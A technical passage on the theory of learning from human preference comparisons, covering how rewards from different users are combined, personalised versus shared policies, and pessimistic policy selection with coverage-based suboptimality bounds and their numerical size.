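J_W(π) = E_{x∼ρ}[ W( r_1(x, π(x)), …, r_M(x, π(x)) ) ]

SubOpt_W(π) = max_π′ J_W(π′) − J_W(π)

The analysis covers three choices of W. The utilitarian function adds up the rewards, the Nash function multiplies them, and the leximin function takes the lowest. The Nash and leximin functions first subtract each person's reward for the worst action in that context, which removes the unknown level of that person's rewards. The learner must also estimate this lowest reward, so the record must be informative about both the best shared response and the response each person likes least.

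The functions differ most when a compromise is available. Suppose half the population assigns a reward of 1 to option A, 0 to option B and 0.4 to a compromise, while the other half swaps the rewards for A and B. A and B each have an average reward of 0.5 and the compromise has 0.4, so the utilitarian function ranks the compromise last. The Nash and leximin functions rank it first, because A and B each give half the population a reward of 0. If the compromise were worth 0.9 to everyone, all three functions would rank it first.

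Zhong and colleagues use a version of this example to argue against pooling. If people always pick the option they prefer, every pair splits evenly in the pooled data, and a single reward model gives all three options the same reward. The argument assumes that choices are noiseless. Under the BTL model, a compromise worth 0.9 would beat each of the other options in 59% of the pooled comparisons, so it would have the highest pooled reward.

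The Nash and leximin functions give no guidance about x₁ in the two-user example, because each of the only two replies is the worst one for one user and so scores zero. Zhong and colleagues take the minimum within each context before averaging, while Chakraborty and colleagues average before taking the minimum. A policy that favours one group in half the contexts and the other group in the rest can do badly when the minimum is taken first but well when the averaging is done first.

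Park and colleagues use a family of rules with an adjustable parameter α:

Agg_α(r_1, …, r_N) = (1/α) log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(α r_i) )

They define Agg_α as the plain average at α = 0. As α falls towards minus infinity, Agg_α approaches the lowest reward, so a more negative α gives more weight to the people who are worst off. They then measure the gap with Agg_α in place of W. In x₁, the short reply scores higher under the average, 0.55 to 0.50, but the detailed reply scores higher at α = −1, 0.456 to 0.452. The "best shared policy" therefore depends on a moral choice about how to weigh people against each other. Except at α = 0, it also depends on reward levels that comparisons do not determine.

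People may also disagree about how to combine several objectives. *Projection Optimization* (2025) lets each group have its own method, represented by a set of outcomes that the group finds acceptable. One of its criteria is a weighted sum of the squared distances from the policy's expected rewards to each group's set.

People can also gain by exaggerating when their reports affect a shared policy. Park and colleagues give an example in which people state how strongly they favour each of two answers, and the system takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 1. Everyone but one person gives the first answer 20%, and the last person gives it 60%. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer ends up with 33%. By claiming 87% instead, the last person can raise that to 60%. Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect of their reports on others, which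 would be hard to do with ordinary annotators. Someone whose policy depends only on their own comparisons has no such reason to exaggerate.

### Personalised and global policies

Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, distinguish policies by whether they have access to user features, such as age and education. Write z for these features and let ρ be the joint distribution of z and x. A personalised policy uses both, and a global policy uses only x:

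J_personal(π) = E_{(z,x)∼ρ}[ r(z, x, π(z, x)) ]

J_global(π) = E_{(z,x)∼ρ}[ r(z, x, π(x)) ]

In each case, they define the gap relative to the best policy of the same kind. In their example, a scientifically minded adult who asks "What is a star?" might want an answer about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old might want one about a glowing ball in the sky. A personalised policy can give each of them the answer that suits them. The global policy has to choose one answer for everyone, and its gap is zero if that answer is the best single choice for the population.

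The model assumes that a user's rewards depend only on z and the action's features. If two people with the same age and education want different answers, the "personalised" policy is a shared policy for everyone of that age and education. It has its own irreducible loss, given by the formula for L within each such group.

Lee and colleagues allow the global policy's deployment population to differ from the one that supplied the data. For example, college students might provide the comparisons for a system meant for preschoolers. In the two-user example, suppose A-type users supplied 60% of the data but are only 10% of the eventual users. The best global policy for the population that supplied the data gives a short response in x₁ and a detailed one in x₂. Among the eventual users, its average gap is 0.441, compared with 0.056 for "always detailed", the best global policy for them. Its gap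 to that policy is the difference, 0.385.

A learner who knows how rewards depend on z can recalculate the best global policy for the new population without collecting new comparisons. This works well if the new population is a different mixture of the same kinds of people. It is much riskier if the record contains no preschoolers, since the learner must assume that a formula fitted to adults also holds for small children.

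The choice between these criteria depends partly on what the developer can do. Measuring against each user's own optimum accounts for disagreement between users, but to reach that optimum the learner needs data on every user or a way to infer their preferences from other people's. Park and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a language model for each person may be impractical, and propose one model per cluster of similar users. They still add up the gaps to each user's own optimum, so the total includes the loss from sharing a model within a cluster. Using more clusters reduces this loss but leaves less data for each model.

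A shared policy may be the only option when the system cannot tell what type of user it is serving. Shirali and colleagues add that it may also be better when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. If one answer must serve everyone, the gap to the best shared policy is a fair measure of how well the learner did, though L is still worth reporting as the loss from sharing. Personalisation also does not always help in practice. Kang notes that some studies find personalised methods better, while others find that non-personalised ones often match or beat them.

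### When the contexts change

People may ask a deployed system different questions from those in ρ. Let ρ′ be the new context distribution, and suppose that no context becomes more than C times as likely, so ρ′(x) ≤ C ρ(x) for every x. The loss g_u(x) is never negative, and the user's best action in each context stays the same. Therefore

SubOpt′_u(π) = Σ_x ρ′(x) g_u(x) ≤ C Σ_x ρ(x) g_u(x) = C · SubOpt_u(π)

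The gap grows by at most a factor of C. Swapping the probabilities of x₁ and x₂ in the example gives C = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Under "always short", A's gap then rises from 0.18 to 0.42, which exactly reaches the limit because the policy's only mistake is in the context that became more common. Under "always detailed", A's gap falls from 0.56 to 0.24.

This bound doesn't apply to contexts that had probability zero before, since no finite C covers them. Their effect on the gap can still be bounded if rewards are limited. If reward differences never exceed 2, as Liu and colleagues assume, and 5% of the new requests are of an entirely new kind while the other 95% follow the old distribution, the new kind adds at most 0.1 to the gap. That would still be a large increase for a policy whose gap was 0.02.

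The same argument applies when the mix of users changes, provided we measure each user against their own optimum. If no combination of user and context becomes more than C times as likely, the average gap grows by at most a factor of C. When the share of B-type users rises from 40% to 90%, the average gap of "short in x₁, detailed in x₂" rises from 0.196 to 0.441, a factor of 2.25, which again equals C. This bound does not apply to the gap to the best shared policy, which rises from zero to 0.385 in this example because the new population has a different best shared policy.

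## Why the policy should be chosen pessimistically

All of these measures apply to a given policy, but the learner has to choose one using estimated rewards instead of true ones. If it chooses the greedy policy, the one with the highest estimated expected reward, the gap can stay large even when the record contains plenty of information about the user's best responses, because one unlucky comparison can make a bad response look good.

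### How an error in the reward becomes a gap

Only one user matters here, so we can drop the subscript u. Let θ* be the user's true weights, θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate, and π̂ the policy that the learner chooses. Write Ĵ(π) for the expected reward of π under θ̂ instead of θ*. Adding and subtracting Ĵ(π*) and Ĵ(π̂) splits the suboptimality gap into three terms:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

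| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) | How much the estimate undervalues the optimal policy |
| Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) | How much better the optimal policy looks than the learned one |
| Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) | How much the estimate overvalues the learned policy |

If π̂ is the greedy policy, no policy has a higher estimated reward, so π̂ can be worse than the optimal policy π* only if the estimate is too low for π* or too high for π̂. Jin and colleagues proved a version of this identity for sequences of decisions, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to comparisons.

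Overvaluing π̂ is the more dangerous error. The optimal policy π* depends on the user's true rewards and not on the data, so its estimated reward is about as likely to be too high as too low. But the learner picks π̂ because its estimated reward is high, and errors in the estimate can make it too high. Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation", since the chosen policy and the errors depend on the same data.

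They illustrate this with a simpler problem in which the learner sees noisy rewards instead of comparisons. Suppose one action has a true reward of 1 and the record contains 100 observations of it. Twenty other actions have a true reward of 0 and one observation each. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the good action is accurate to about 0.1. But the highest of the other twenty estimates is 1.9 on average, so the greedy policy picks a worthless action about 97% of the time.

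Suppose the learner subtracts two standard errors from each estimate. The good action's estimate falls by 0.2 and each of the others falls by 2, so the good action ranks first about 95% of the time. Ranking options by a lower confidence bound instead of by the estimate itself is called pessimism. Online learners usually do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertainty, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If they try an overvalued action, the new data can correct the mistake.

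### How accurate the estimated weights are

To build a lower confidence bound from comparisons, we need to know how far θ̂ can be from θ*. The answer depends on the information matrix, which averages the outer products of the feature differences z_i over the user's n comparisons:

Σ = (1/n) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ R, where R = C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

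Here d is the number of features, B is the maximum length of the weight vector, λ is a small positive number, I is the identity matrix, and C is an unspecified constant. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the bound R falls as 1/√n.

The norm on the left does not measure ordinary distance. For an error vector Δ = θ̂ − θ*,

‖Δ‖²_{Σ+λI} = (1/n) Σ_i (Δ · z_i)² + λ‖Δ‖²

Apart from the small λ term, this is the average squared error in the reward differences between the recorded pairs. The lemma therefore guarantees accuracy on pairs like those the user has already compared, but θ̂ can still be badly wrong in a direction along which the compared pairs hardly differ.

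The constant γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid under the limits on features and weights. If a user nearly always picks the same response, the choices carry little information about whether the reward difference is large or very large. The lemma as printed gives γ = 1/(2 + e^{LB} + e^{−LB}), where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. However, the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long as either one, so the proof uses 2LB in place of LB. With 2LB and L = B = 1, as in Liu and colleagues' model, γ is about 0.1, which multiplies the main part of the bound by almost ten.

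The proof compares how well the MLE θ̂ and the true weights θ* fit the record. By definition, θ̂ fits at least as well. But the log-likelihood curves downwards around θ* at a rate of at least γ in this norm, so a weight vector far from θ* can fit better only because of randomness in the user's choices. That randomness is about √((d + log(1/δ))/n) in size, and dividing by γ gives the bound. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound of the same form for annotators who rank several responses, when the learner splits each ranking into pairs, even though pairs from the same ranking are dependent.

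The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts this bound into one for any reward difference of interest. For a feature difference m,

|(θ̂ − θ*) · m| ≤ R ‖m‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}

The second factor measures how much larger the error can be for m than for a typical recorded pair. Suppose there are two features, and 99 comparisons have z = (1, 0) while one has z = (0, 1). If λ is negligible, this factor is about 1 when m = (1, 0) and 10 when m = (0, 1).

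### The pessimistic algorithm

Zhu and colleagues turn the error bound into a way of choosing a policy:

1. Form the confidence set Θ of all allowed weight vectors within R of θ̂ in the norm above. It contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward under any weight vector in Θ.
3. Choose the policy for which this worst case is best.

With φ̄(π) for the policy's average features, as before, the worst case is

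J_low(π) = min_{θ∈Θ} θ · (φ̄(π) − v) = θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − R ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}

The formula on the right ignores the separate limits on the weights; including them could only raise the minimum. The vector v is a fixed reference point, which we can set to zero for now. The algorithm then subtracts a penalty from the estimated expected reward. The penalty is large if the policy's average features point in a direction where the record contains little information.

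When J_low replaces Ĵ in the three-term identity, the term J_low(π*) − J_low(π̂) is at most zero because the algorithm maximises J_low. If Θ contains θ*, J_low is also at most the true expected reward for every policy, so the learner cannot overvalue the policy it chooses. This holds even though the learner selected π̂ using the same data, because the lower bound is valid for all policies at once whenever Θ contains θ*.

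Only the undervaluation of π* is left. The estimate can be too low by the size of the penalty, and the algorithm then subtracts the penalty itself, which gives

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2R ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}

This is Theorem 3.2 of the paper, except that the theorem absorbs the factor of 2 into C. The norm is the coverage coefficient, and the only policy it involves is the optimal one. The guarantee would therefore be just as strong if the record were uninformative about millions of bad responses. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a similar result for a broad class of risk measures, and its bound also depends only on the estimation error at the optimal policy.

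The proof doesn't use the optimality of π*, so we can replace π* with any other policy on both sides of the inequality. If the record covers π* badly but covers some decent policy well, the learned policy will be nearly as good as the decent one, or better.

However, the policy-level penalty is harder to use in practice because it depends on features averaged over all contexts. The learner must therefore choose the actions for different contexts together, whereas with known rewards it could choose the best action in each context separately. Xiong and colleagues analyse an alternative that subtracts a separate penalty from the reward of each response, so existing training methods can use the reduced rewards directly. The bound is weaker, because the average of the individual penalties is at least as large as the penalty on the average features.

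### The reference vector

Zhu and colleagues explain v using an example with one context and two actions, whose features are φ(a₀) = (1, 1) and φ(a₁) = (1, 0). The actions differ only in the second feature, so every comparison has z = (0, 1) or its negative, and Σ has a single non-zero entry. The first weight cannot be learned, but it doesn't affect which action is better because both actions have the same first feature.

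With v = 0, the penalty still includes the uncertainty about that weight. If a₀ is the better action, the coverage coefficient is √(1/λ + 1/(1+λ)), which is about 10 for λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ approaches 0. With v = φ(a₁), only the difference (0, 1) remains, and the coefficient is at most 1.

For a fixed weight vector, subtracting v changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, but it also changes the penalties, so it can change which policy the pessimistic learner picks. When v = φ(a₁), the penalty for a₁ is zero, and the learner chooses a₀ only if a₀'s estimated advantage is larger than its penalty. Choosing v therefore sets a default, which the learner keeps until there is enough evidence against it. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

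Xiong and colleagues use the average features of an available reference policy, such as the language model before preference training. The reference policy then has J_low = 0, so the learned policy has J_low of at least 0. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's true expected reward is no lower than the reference policy's, however poor the coverage.

### A greedy policy that more data does not improve

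Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues shows that the greedy policy can fail where the pessimistic one succeeds. There is one context with four actions, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with a₁, 1 with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 with a₂ |
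| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | None |

The user's reward for a₃ is 1 higher than for a₂, but under the BTL model the user still picks a₂ 27% of the time. If the user picks a₂ in the only comparison between the two, the estimate of the first weight will almost certainly be positive. Then a₁ has a higher estimated reward than a₄, and a₂ has a higher one than a₃, because the actions in each pair differ only in the first feature. The greedy policy therefore picks a₁ or a₂, with a gap of 1.0 or 1.1. Further comparisons between a₁ and a₂ give information only about the second weight, so they do not correct the mistake.

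By the theorem, the expected gap is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. One step of the published proof assumes that n is above 500, but the result holds without this assumption because the sign of the first weight is enough to rule out a₃ and a₄. The only exception is that the limit on the weights' length can make the first weight negative when nearly all the other comparisons favour a₁. The probability of this is at most about 2%, so the expected gap is above 0.25 for every n.

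The pessimistic policy does much better. With v = 0, the coverage coefficient of a₄ is at most √(n/(n−1)), which is close to 1, so Theorem 3.2 gives a gap that falls as 1/√n with high probability. The coefficient of a₁ is about √n, which cancels the decline in R, so the penalty for a₁ stays roughly constant as the record grows.

The record contains no comparisons with a₄, but the learner can still discover that a₄ is good. The feature difference between a₄ and a₃ is (0, 1, 0), the same as between a₁ and a₂, so the learner can estimate the value of the second feature from the many comparisons of a₁ and a₂, even though both are bad actions. But if the penalty is two standard errors, the learner will typically stay with a₃, which has a suboptimality gap of 0.1, until it has about 1,600 comparisons.

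Methods that skip the reward model can fail in a similar way. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single sample of a low-reward action can lead many preference optimisation methods, including Direct Preference Optimization, to a highly suboptimal policy, even if the data covers the high-reward actions well.

### When the greedy policy is good enough

If the record is informative in every direction, the learner does not need pessimism to get a small gap. For the greedy policy, the two estimation errors combine into

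SubOpt(π̂) ≤ (θ̂ − θ*) · (φ̄(π̂) − φ̄(π*)) ≤ R ‖φ̄(π̂) − φ̄(π*)‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}

Let s be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the amount of information per comparison in the worst-covered direction. The last norm is at most 2L/√s. If s stays above some fixed positive number as the record grows, the greedy policy's gap also falls as 1/√n. In the four-action example, it would be enough for half of the comparisons to be between a₂ and a₃. (The third feature is zero for every action, so it needs no coverage.)

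Xiong and colleagues argue that such uniform coverage is very hard for language models, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. This is less of a problem in the linear model, where the record has to cover only d directions rather than every response. Covering them still takes at least d comparisons, which for a language model is usually far more than one annotator provides.

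*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, when the objective includes a KL penalty, using the plain estimate achieves the same rates as earlier results for pessimistic methods. This does not contradict Theorem 3.9, which is about expected reward without the penalty.

### Pessimism with neural networks

For a linear reward, the worst case over Θ has a simple formula. If the reward is a neural network whose features also change during training, the learner would have to search all the networks that fit the record well, which is not feasible. The theory is also weaker, because the error bound that Zhu and colleagues derive for nonlinear rewards contains a term that remains even with unlimited data.

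The most common substitute is to keep the policy close to a reference policy, as InstructGPT does. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as justifying this, since a policy that stays near the source of the data mostly produces responses the data covers. But distance from the reference policy is a crude measure of uncertainty. In the four-action example, a policy that imitates the record would mostly choose a₁ and a₂, the two worst actions, although the record contains enough information to recommend a₄. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) argues more generally that staying near the data is a special case of pessimism, and a trivial one compared with methods that estimate the uncertainty.

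Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic. At each step, they sample several responses to a prompt and select the one that the current reward model scores highest. They then train the reward model to lower the scores of the selected responses relative to responses from a reference policy, while still predicting the recorded choices well. A response keeps a high score only if lowering it would conflict with those choices. On a summarisation task, this raised the selected summaries' win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained on the same reward model without a KL penalty moved far from the data and still performed well, which suggests that strictly limiting a policy's distance from the data can exclude good policies.

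*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) sets up a similar contest and proves a bound on the gap without constructing a confidence set. The bound assumes that the data covers the optimal policy's sequences of actions. Kang and Oh tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons each. It narrowly had the best average rank of five methods, but results varied widely between tasks. With 500 comparisons, it succeeded 64% of the time on a button-pressing task where a standard baseline scored below 1%, and 27% of the time on a sweeping task where the baseline scored 87%. The baseline already used a cautious method of offline training, so the experiment does not compare a pessimistic method with a greedy one.

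Another approach is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the models' scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[ e^{−r/β} ]

The average is over the models' scores r for one response, and β controls the degree of pessimism. A very large β gives the mean score, and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean score minus a penalty, which is the variance divided by 2β.

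That approximation can be very inaccurate. Suppose eight models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the mean minus the scaled variance is about −2.96, far below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues also stress that the result is only as good as the estimate of uncertainty. If all the models make the same mistake, their scores will not differ, and the penalty will be too small where it matters most.

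In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate uncertainty from how unusual a response is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract the network's prediction error from the reward. In their main test, a language model writes N solutions to a school maths problem and the system picks the one with the highest score. With the plain reward model, accuracy peaks at 79.3%, then falls to 71.5% at N = 512, because a larger sample contains more bad solutions that the reward model overvalues. With the penalty, accuracy at N = 512 is 81.1%.

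The penalty achieves 80.3% without a reward model, and on two harder benchmarks it does better alone than combined with the reward. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing typical responses. That is sensible for maths problems that the model usually gets right, but it could fail when a user's favourite response is unusual.

One can also try to reduce errors instead of penalising them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly adjusts the reward model to be more accurate on the current policy's responses, without collecting new comparisons. This makes better use of the record but cannot add information the record lacks. In the four-action example, there would still be only one comparison for learning the first weight.

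### The price of pessimism

A pessimistic learner avoids responses that the data covers poorly, including those that the user would have loved. In extreme cases it may find nothing to recommend. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a problem with two candidate responses, neither of which is good under every reward function that fits the data. If the learner scores each response by its own lowest reward under these functions, both score zero, and it has no basis for choosing between them.

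Zhu and colleagues' algorithm takes the worst case for each policy as a whole, which can be less pessimistic than taking it for each response separately. Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well. One gives 1 to the first response and 0 to the second, and the other does the reverse. Each response has a worst-case reward of 0, but a policy that picks between them with equal probability has a worst-case expected reward of 0.5.

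The loss from pessimism also falls unevenly on users. In the bereavement example, user A's reward is 1 unit higher for the faith-based reply than for the secular one. If A's record contains few comparisons that involve religious content, the penalty on the faith-based reply could exceed its estimated advantage, even if A chose religious replies whenever they were available. With the secular reply as the default, a pessimistic learner would then give A the secular reply, which would reduce A's reward by 1 unit in that context but would not reduce the reward of user B, who prefers the secular reply.

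## What a bound guarantees about the learned policy

A pessimistic learner gives up some good responses in return for a guarantee. For one user with n comparisons, the bound from the last section has the form

SubOpt_u(π̂) ≤ C · (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · K

Here K = ‖φ̄(π*_u) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹} is the coverage coefficient, and the other symbols are as before. The formula leaves out the term with λ. Zhu and colleagues note that λ can be zero if the record contains some information in every direction. Otherwise they suggest a λ proportional to 1/n, which changes the rest of the formula only by a constant factor.

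### The factors

The number of comparisons appears under a square root, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The other factors determine how many comparisons the learner needs for a bound of a given size:

| Factor | What it measures | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The chance that the guarantee fails | Grow slowly, with log(1/δ) |
| d | The number of features | Proportional to d |
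| 1/γ | How little the user's most one-sided choices reveal | Proportional to 1/γ² |
| K | How poorly the record covers the optimal policy | Proportional to K² |

The failure probability δ concerns the randomness in the user's choices. Suppose the same user answered the same questions many times, and the learner trained a new policy on each set of answers. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of these policies would satisfy the bound. Nobody can tell from a single set of answers whether the policy trained on it is one of them.

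When there are many features, reducing δ raises the bound only slightly. With d = 768, reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the bound by less than 1%. This matters for a service that trains a separate policy for each of 1,000 users, because with δ = 0.05 the guarantee could fail for about 50 of them. Dividing δ by 1,000 makes the guarantee hold for all of them at once with 95% probability.

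The factor γ, the smallest slope of the sigmoid, depends on how large the model allows reward differences to be. The slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0, about 0.105 at 2 and less than 0.007 at 5. The bound uses the smallest slope for every comparison, even if most recorded pairs have similar rewards.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the user's average loss over ρ is no larger than the right-hand side, provided that the model's assumptions hold and the learner finds the policy with the best worst case exactly. The model assumes that the user's rewards are linear in known features, that the choices are independent and follow the BTL model, and that the limits on features and weights are correct. Liu and colleagues point out that finding the policy exactly takes an exhaustive search, which is practical only when there are few contexts and actions.

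### What coverage requires

A comparison gives information only about the features in which the two actions differ. If every recorded pair in the bereavement example consists of two faith-based replies with the same amount of religious content, the record contains no information about whether the user likes religious replies.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in simulated sequences of decisions. Its methods generally needed the fewest comparisons when the recorded behaviour was close to optimal. Fully optimal behaviour was an exception, because it had too little variety for the learner to work out the rewards.

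More comparisons do not help with a direction in which no recorded pair differs. Suppose φ̄(π*_u) − v has a component of size c in such a direction. The information matrix is zero there, so K is at least c/√λ. The error bound R from the last section is at least C√λ·B, where B is the limit on the length of the weight vector. λ cancels in the product of K and R, which is therefore at least C·c·B for any n. The data provide no information about this direction beyond the limit B. This lower bound is zero only if the reference vector v has the same component in this direction as φ̄(π*_u), so that c is zero.

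Comparisons can still provide information about two actions that no user has compared directly. Zhu and colleagues observe that when there is a single context and each action has its own feature, the information matrix describes a graph, with actions as points and comparisons as lines. If the graph is connected, the learner can estimate the reward difference between any two actions, but indirect evidence is weaker. With v set to the features of action b, the coverage coefficient of action a is 1 after 100 direct comparisons of a and b. If the user instead compares each of them 50 times with a third action, the coefficient is 2, so the learner needs four times as many comparisons for the same bound.

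Many papers replace K with a simpler quantity based on s, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which does not depend on the optimal policy. For any vector m,

‖m‖_{Σ⁻¹} ≤ ‖m‖ / √s

Liu and colleagues use this step to get a bound that grows with √(d/λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the total information matrix and is roughly n times s. The bound is small only if the record is informative in every direction, including directions irrelevant to the optimal policy.

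In the four-action example from the last section, only one of the n comparisons is informative about the first feature. If we leave out the unused third feature, the smallest eigenvalue is 1/n, so the minimum-eigenvalue bound stays constant as n grows, while the bound that uses K falls as 1/√n.

The minimum-eigenvalue bound is fairly weak in high dimensions, even when the record is perfectly balanced. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the difference between two of them has length at most 2, so the eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 4. The smallest eigenvalue, s, is then at most 4/d, so 1/√s is at least √d/2, or about 14 when d = 768. At best, this form of the bound scales as d/√n instead of √(d/n).

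### General rewards and sequences of decisions

The coverage coefficient above depends on a linear reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend it to any class of reward functions, such as neural networks, in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For each function r in the class G, they look at its error e_r(a, a′), the amount by which r gets the reward difference between two responses wrong. Their coefficient is

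K_G = max over r in G of E_target[ e_r(a, a′) ] / √( E_record[ e_r(a, a′)² ] )

In the numerator, a comes from the policy that the learner wants to match and a′ from a reference policy. In the denominator, both responses come from the record. The coefficient is large if some function in the class fits the recorded pairs well but is badly wrong about the target policy. (If every ratio is negative, the coefficient is zero.)

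The algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the choices almost as well as the best-fitting one. It then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference policy across these functions. The bound has the same form as before, with d replaced by the logarithm of a bracketing number, which is roughly the number of noticeably different choice patterns that the class of reward functions can produce. For linear rewards this logarithm is about d, so the bound matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

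For nonlinear rewards, Zhan and colleagues prove a stronger result than Zhu and colleagues, because their bound goes to zero as n grows. They achieve this by limiting the error in predicted reward differences instead of the error in the weights. However, the bound still requires the true reward to be in the class, and finding the worst-case policy is computationally hard in general.

A richer class of reward functions needs better coverage. If the class contains every possible reward function, K_G can be as large as the square root of the highest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability in the record. If the target policy always gives one particular response to a prompt, and the record contains that response in one of every 10,000 samples, the ratio is 10,000. K_G can then reach 100, which multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 10,000. A linear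 reward avoids this if more common responses have similar features.

Zhan and colleagues also study people who compare whole sequences of decisions, such as two long conversations. Offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards often needs only per-step coverage, meaning that each good action appears often enough at its own step, but learning from comparisons of whole sequences needs more. For example, suppose a chatbot gives two replies, each either brief or detailed, and the data contain only comparisons between brief-then-detailed and detailed-then-brief conversations. Each kind of reply appears half the time at each step, so per-step coverage is good. But someone who always wants detail and someone who always wants brevity would both be indifferent between these conversations, so the learner cannot tell them apart.

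Zhan and colleagues prove this limitation in general. For any level of per-step coverage short of perfect, there are problems where the expected gap stays above a fixed positive number however many comparisons the learner has, even if the reward is a sum of per-step rewards. The learner needs coverage of whole sequences, which can be exponentially harder to get. For example, if the recorded action is optimal half the time at each of ten steps, independently, only about one in 1,000 recorded sequences is optimal at every step.

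When the learner must also estimate how the situation changes after each action, the bound gains a second term for errors in those estimates. Coverage of individual steps is enough for this term.

### What no offline method can avoid

A better algorithm might seem to be the way to reduce these requirements, but Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues limits what it could achieve. Consider all linear problems with a coverage coefficient of at most K, where K is at least 2 and d is above 6. Once n exceeds a constant times dK², every method has some problem in this family on which its gap is at least

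c · K · √(d/n)

for some constant c above zero. This matches the way the upper bound depends on coverage, dimension and sample size.

The theorem therefore shows that no offline method can guarantee a gap that falls as 1/n on every problem in the family, or avoid needing more data when the number of features doubles. Pessimism already achieves the best possible worst-case scaling in K, d and n, and only the constant and the dependence on γ could be improved.

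The theorem does not imply that every problem is this hard. A method may do much better when the best action has a much higher reward than the others. The lower bound is also based on only one user's comparisons, so data from similar users could help. It contains no slope factor. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work on single users has reduced the factor 1/γ to 1/√γ, but whether the same is possible when pooling data from groups of users is an open question.

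*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a newer lower bound for every method that learns only from comparisons of a base policy's responses, including Direct Preference Optimization. If a different language model generated the responses, coverage has to be measured against that model. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Foster and colleagues about learners that start from a given base policy. In the worst case, the number of samples such a learner needs grows exponentially with how strongly the target policy concentrates on high rewards, even if the learner can collect new data.

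### A bound in numbers

Liu and colleagues describe texts with 768 features in their experiments and use up to 1,000 comparisons per user. We can put these numbers into the bound with C = 1 and K = 1, leaving out the small contribution of δ. If reward differences can reach 2, as in their model, the inverse slope is 2 + e² + e⁻², or about 9.5. The bound is then

9.5 × √(768/1000) ≈ 8.3

This is useless as a guarantee, because no gap can exceed 2 in this model. The bound falls below 2 only after about 17,400 comparisons, and it reaches 0.1 after about 7 million. If the model allows larger reward differences, the numbers become much worse:

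| Largest reward difference | Inverse slope | Bound at n = 1,000 | Comparisons for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 2 million |
| 2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 7 million |
| 3 | 22 | 19 | 38 million |
| 5 | 150 | 132 | 1.7 billion |

The first column also gives the largest possible gap, so the bound at n = 1,000 is uninformative in every row. Real annotators supply far fewer comparisons than the last column requires. In the Reddit summarisation dataset that Liu and colleagues use, 76 people contributed between 2 and just over 18,000 comparisons each. Only the most prolific supplied enough to bring the bound below 2.

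Both simplifications make the bound look better than it is. With the explicit constants from Liu and colleagues' error bound, and with λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound for a single user is about 22 instead of 8.3. A coverage coefficient of 1 is also optimistic. In the minimum-eigenvalue form, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.3 billion comparisons, even with a perfectly balanced record.

Better theory that replaces 1/γ with 1/√γ reduces the 7 million comparisons to about 730,000. With the 32 learned features that Barreto and colleagues used in several of their experiments, the original bound would fall below 2 after about 730 comparisons and reach 0.1 after about 290,000. Even 730 comparisons is far more than a typical annotator supplies.

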